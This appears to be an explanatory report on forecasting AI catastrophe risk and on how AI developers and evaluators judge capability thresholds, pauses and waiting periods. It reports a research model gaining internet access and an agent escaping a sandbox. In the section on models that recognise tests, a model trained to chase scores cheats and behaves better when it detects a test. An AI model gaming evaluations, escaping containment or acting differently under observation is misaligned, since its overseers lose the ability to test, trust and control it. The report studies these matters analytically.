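People from both camps worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its writing group included Kapoor, Kasirzadeh and two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Narayanan and Russell were senior advisers. Contributors did not have to agree with every sentence, but the text is a good guide to what such a group could accept.

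According to the report, AI's abilities were improving quickly but unevenly, and progress until 2030 might slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. The evidence could not show whether present abilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control of AI. Economists cited in the report disagree about jobs. Some expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

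The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. The 2026 edition did not settle the disagreement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and he named deception and cheating by AI models among the new evidence (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The 2026 edition stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, so it does not cover the break-ins of summer 2026.

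Experts therefore agree more about what is unknown than about what will happen. This leaves governments with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". They may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

### What experts forecast

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, is the most detailed recent survey. It consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

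The experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. They did this first for a world that takes no new measures against AI risks, and then for one that takes practical, cost-effective ones. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

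| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical measures, five did, and none fell below 5%. Only some of these risks involve unintended effects. The weapons category is about deliberate harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and accidents. Misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is closer to the subject of this report.

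For its 2026 report on global risks, the World Economic Forum asked a broader group of more than 1,300 experts to rate the likely severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The respondents evidently expect the problem to grow, but the ranking doesn't measure how probable it is. AI could rank higher over ten years partly because people expect other risks, such as trade conflicts, to fade. The category also includes intentional harm.

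Chan and colleagues' September 2026 warning about automated research has more than 20 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists the three risks they describe: AI could change faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and checks on power could weaken. They write that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction, but they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain.

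This argument comes from a self-selected group, so it can't show what most researchers think. But the signers notably include senior people at competing companies, who signed in a personal capacity. Their companies might benefit from looking powerful, but several of the measures they request, such as outside auditors and a limit on the speed of progress, would restrict those companies.

Before the latest advances in AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

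### How far to trust these forecasts

People who study AI risks, or volunteer for a survey about them, are probably more worried than other experts. Where Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to their Delphi study, 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting. In an earlier forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave about 0.4%. The specialists may have known more about AI but less about how rarely extreme predictions come true.

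Answers also depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

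Another problem is that the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more, so by that measure a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. An expert who expected a costly software failure could give the same answer as one who expected a deadly pandemic. Forecasters in two earlier tournaments gave far lower chances for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least 800 million people.

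The averages may also not show how divided the experts are. If 80 experts said 5% and 20 said 85%, the average would be 21%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

Readers also cannot add up the chances for different risks, because the combined chance depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but it would be only 10% if the same event counted under all 18 headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they expect the risks to be related.

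No societal-scale AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't estimate the chance of one from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. The four years without one since ChatGPT's release are weak evidence about the risk, because even if the chance had been 50% every year, four such years in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The chance is also likely to change as the systems do. Saeri and colleagues' forecasts will be hard to judge even in 2030, because an expert who gives a 21% chance of catastrophe still thinks it probably won't happen.

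## How do developers and evaluators judge whether the danger is close?

A forecast for 2030 does little to help a company decide next month whether to release a model, so AI developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way, and they test new models for those abilities. Models are nearing the maximum scores on tests of their ability to do AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for such research, based on expectations about future models that outsiders cannot check.

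### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold has three parts: a named ability, a test for it, and safeguards that the developer promises to have ready once a model has the ability. In a made-up threshold for biological weapons, the named ability is helping an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. To test for it, the developer asks some novices to plan the work with the model's help and others to plan it with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the developer must guard the model's weights more closely and add filters that block questions about growing dangerous viruses.

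A model that fails an easy test for a dangerous ability clearly lacks that ability. Passing doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company must then find a harder test or assume that it does. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

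Thresholds for AI-driven research are harder to test than this, because the ability belongs to a whole company as much as to one model. In the 2023 version of its safety rules, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The three leading companies have since defined the threshold in different ways. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy.

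| Company | AI speeds up research | AI takes over research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one year, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of the gain | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI researcher exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
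| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A company whose models improved twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, could meet Anthropic's threshold. It would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure. Google's definition has no number, so Google's managers would have to decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI's first definition measures how much help each researcher gets, which can grow a great deal while the company's overall progress hardly changes.

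### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of how close AI is to working alone is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gives the same tasks to a model. One task, training a simple program that sorts data into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. Another, training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it, takes about four hours. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

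chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / T)))

T is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When T equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has an H of 16 hours and a b of 0.6:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
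|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon of 16 hours. Anyone who needs 99% reliability can trust it only with five-minute tasks. These times measure how long the tasks take a person. The model may finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes, and a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work usefully for 16 hours.

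*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study in which the best 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is a doubling roughly every four and a half months.

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and that METR stopped giving precise figures for models above that level. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one would have a 38% chance of solving either at least four or at most one, so it could easily look much better or worse than it is.

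More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. If three people each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it would cost $12,000, and someone would still have to write a program to grade the answers. If horizons kept doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours within a year, more than three working weeks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data because METR treats each human time as exact, even when few or no people finished the task. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an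 error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

A steady trend on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Time horizons are therefore useful for noticing that models have improved, but less useful for deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold about its own research.

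### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months comparing its models with its thresholds. Crossing a threshold now has less strict consequences than it once did. Under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this rule in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the replacement "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

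Anthropic soon had to clarify that its new threshold referred to twice as much progress, because readers could not tell whether it meant that or researchers who were twice as productive. Zinner (2026) sets out the remaining conditions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes all this or expects it.

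METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR said the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered both ways of meeting the threshold. To see whether a model could replace its researchers, Anthropic used CoBench, a test in which the model has to find the causes of technical problems that staff had already solved. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives a score of 62.8%, compared with the 85% that Anthropic thinks a full replacement would reach. Anthropic also concluded that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2.

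Anthropic put the risk at "low" but was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements, including those in Model 2, an unreleased system that staff had found noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning rather than the danger itself. It most fears a loop in which AI brings gains within a year equivalent to between a thousand and ten billion times as much compute.

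That distinction explains how METR could agree with Anthropic about the danger but doubt its conclusion about the early-warning threshold. In a review published on 5 November, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers at both organisations who worked on the question leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagreed, according to thezvi.

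Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Such estimates have a wide margin of error, so the data could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold, and honest people can disagree about it.

### How Anthropic decided it had met its threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Much of the story therefore comes from its share prospectus and the prospectus's amendments, which Zinner compared line by line.

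| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic has not met the threshold, though it is less sure than before |
| 26 October | Anthropic might recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | This has happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed it |
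| 9 November | Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Five days earlier, according to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

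A company has good reason to base its decision on what it expects, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a model was in development. If it waits for a clear trend, it will act months late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had missed an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much of a speedup it expects, and its forecasts for future models are among the material it kept out of METR's public assessment.

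Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists four safeguards that it plans to complete by then:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- a state it calls "eyes on everything", with records of all critical development work and AI that searches them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, partly by examining the model's internal workings
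- a team that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the last of these was complete for its filters against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. The second was further from complete in August. AI monitors were checking much of what Claude did inside the company, but staff reviewed only about 50 records a week by hand. A second filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's trials. Mowshowitz objects that even the complete list would do little about AI progress that is too fast or power concentrating in a few hands.

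### The waiting period

On 30 November, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced two further steps. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The company also moved the start of the next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic had also postponed its own staff's full use of one frontier model.

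In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One would require every company at the frontier to observe a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the overall pace of frontier AI. He still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

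A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models, and a runaway in the strict mathematical sense would require that time to shrink towards zero. If a company waited 14 days before each new model could help with the next, it would get at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait changes little now, because a new frontier model can take three months or more to train, and especially because researchers can keep using the previous model. It would start to matter if generations became much shorter, but it would not limit how much each model could improve on the last.

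### Objections to the plan

The most practical objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the training run begin. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, which is often unclear. For instance, a better way to detect a model's mistakes is also a better way to train the next model.

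Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and had listed it as a business risk. New products still came out on time. Tech Trenches concedes that the early disclosure supports Anthropic on one point. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so some delay probably did take place.

A law would face the same difficulty abroad. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express, written about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, compares the idea with the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. The problem is easier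 at home, since inspectors inside a company could check its records to see which model worked on what. A wait required by law would therefore depend heavily on the evaluators Amodei also asks for.

Others distrust the motive. In September the heads of OpenAI and other rivals endorsed Amodei's call within days, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that in any other industry people would call such an agreement a cartel. It gives more weight to promises that require a sacrifice from the company than to demands that also bind its competitors. By that standard the 14-day wait deserves some credit, but the proposed law could also protect the companies already in the lead. Il Foglio also questions whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly built sandbox requires a global agreement on pace, when better containment, quick reporting of incidents and full liability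 might be enough. Those measures might well have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but they would do much less about research that speeds up while every agent stays contained.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts they would be strong enough. On thezvi, he argues that a company could meet a legal duty to publish risk assessments with a document written just to comply, and that evaluators inside the companies were promised employee-like access but have so far received less.

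### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had announced a shorter list of restrictions on 18 August, when it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

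OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. It also has its strongest models continually search for weaknesses in their own containment, so that staff can fix those weaknesses. Once someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a model is safe enough, and reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release.

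The trigger here was an event, not a capability threshold. An event is easier to recognise, and no one has to decide whether 1.97 is close enough to 2. But it comes after something has already gone wrong, and a company can only react to what its staff notice and take seriously. OpenAI did not stop its test in response to the June alert, so a 35-second switch would have made no difference that day. OpenAI alone also decided when it was safe to resume, just as Anthropic will decide in January.

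### Models that recognise tests

A test result is misleading if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, and one of its own experiments shows how large the effect can be. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by almost any means. It cheated often on a set of impossible coding tasks. When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less and often stated in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. Presenting the tasks this way had little effect on the model before this training.

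A model cannot pretend to solve a hard problem, so a high score is good evidence that it has the ability, unless it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat. But a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly, or behave well until the test ends. As models get better at recognising tests, it becomes harder to show that a dangerous ability or habit is absent, which a company needs to show before a release.

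### Who controls the evidence

Anthropic decides what METR sees and what it may publish, but the terms have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, but it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its November assessment. Anthropic cut heavily from the report of about 100 pages, though METR could state that its conclusions depended on the missing parts.

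Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also raises the question of METR's independence. One co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and turned it down. METR now requires researchers in that position to leave the project. Some of its staff also have close friends at AI companies. None of this suggests that METR was lenient, but an AI company can withdraw its evaluators' access, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

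Companies also set their own thresholds for danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believes its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. There may be sound reasons for the change, but a threshold gives poor warning if it moves as models approach it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had not used its power to demand an outside audit of the risk reports.

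A legal order could reveal some of the missing evidence. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress order Anthropic to hand over the full assessment.

### What incident counts miss

Records of past incidents might show whether dangerous behaviour is becoming more common. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which is public and built largely from news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before.

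Such a count measures how many incidents are reported, not how much harm they do. A faked photograph adds one to the total, and so does a failure across a chain of hospitals. The count also rises when more people use AI or journalists take more interest in it. If AI use had doubled that year, a 56% rise in incidents would mean 22% fewer incidents for the same amount of use.

Many incidents never reach a public list. METR has catalogued 44 cases, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been investigating tens of thousands. Public lists also leave out slow effects. When petrol margins rose in Germany, or a chatbot's flattery made someone less willing to apologise, there was no single event for a journalist to report.

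There is no public count of the pace of AI-driven research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. Companies could report all three without revealing how any improvement works. The figures would help outsiders judge whether AI's share of the research is growing, and whether progress is speeding up more than the extra effort explains.
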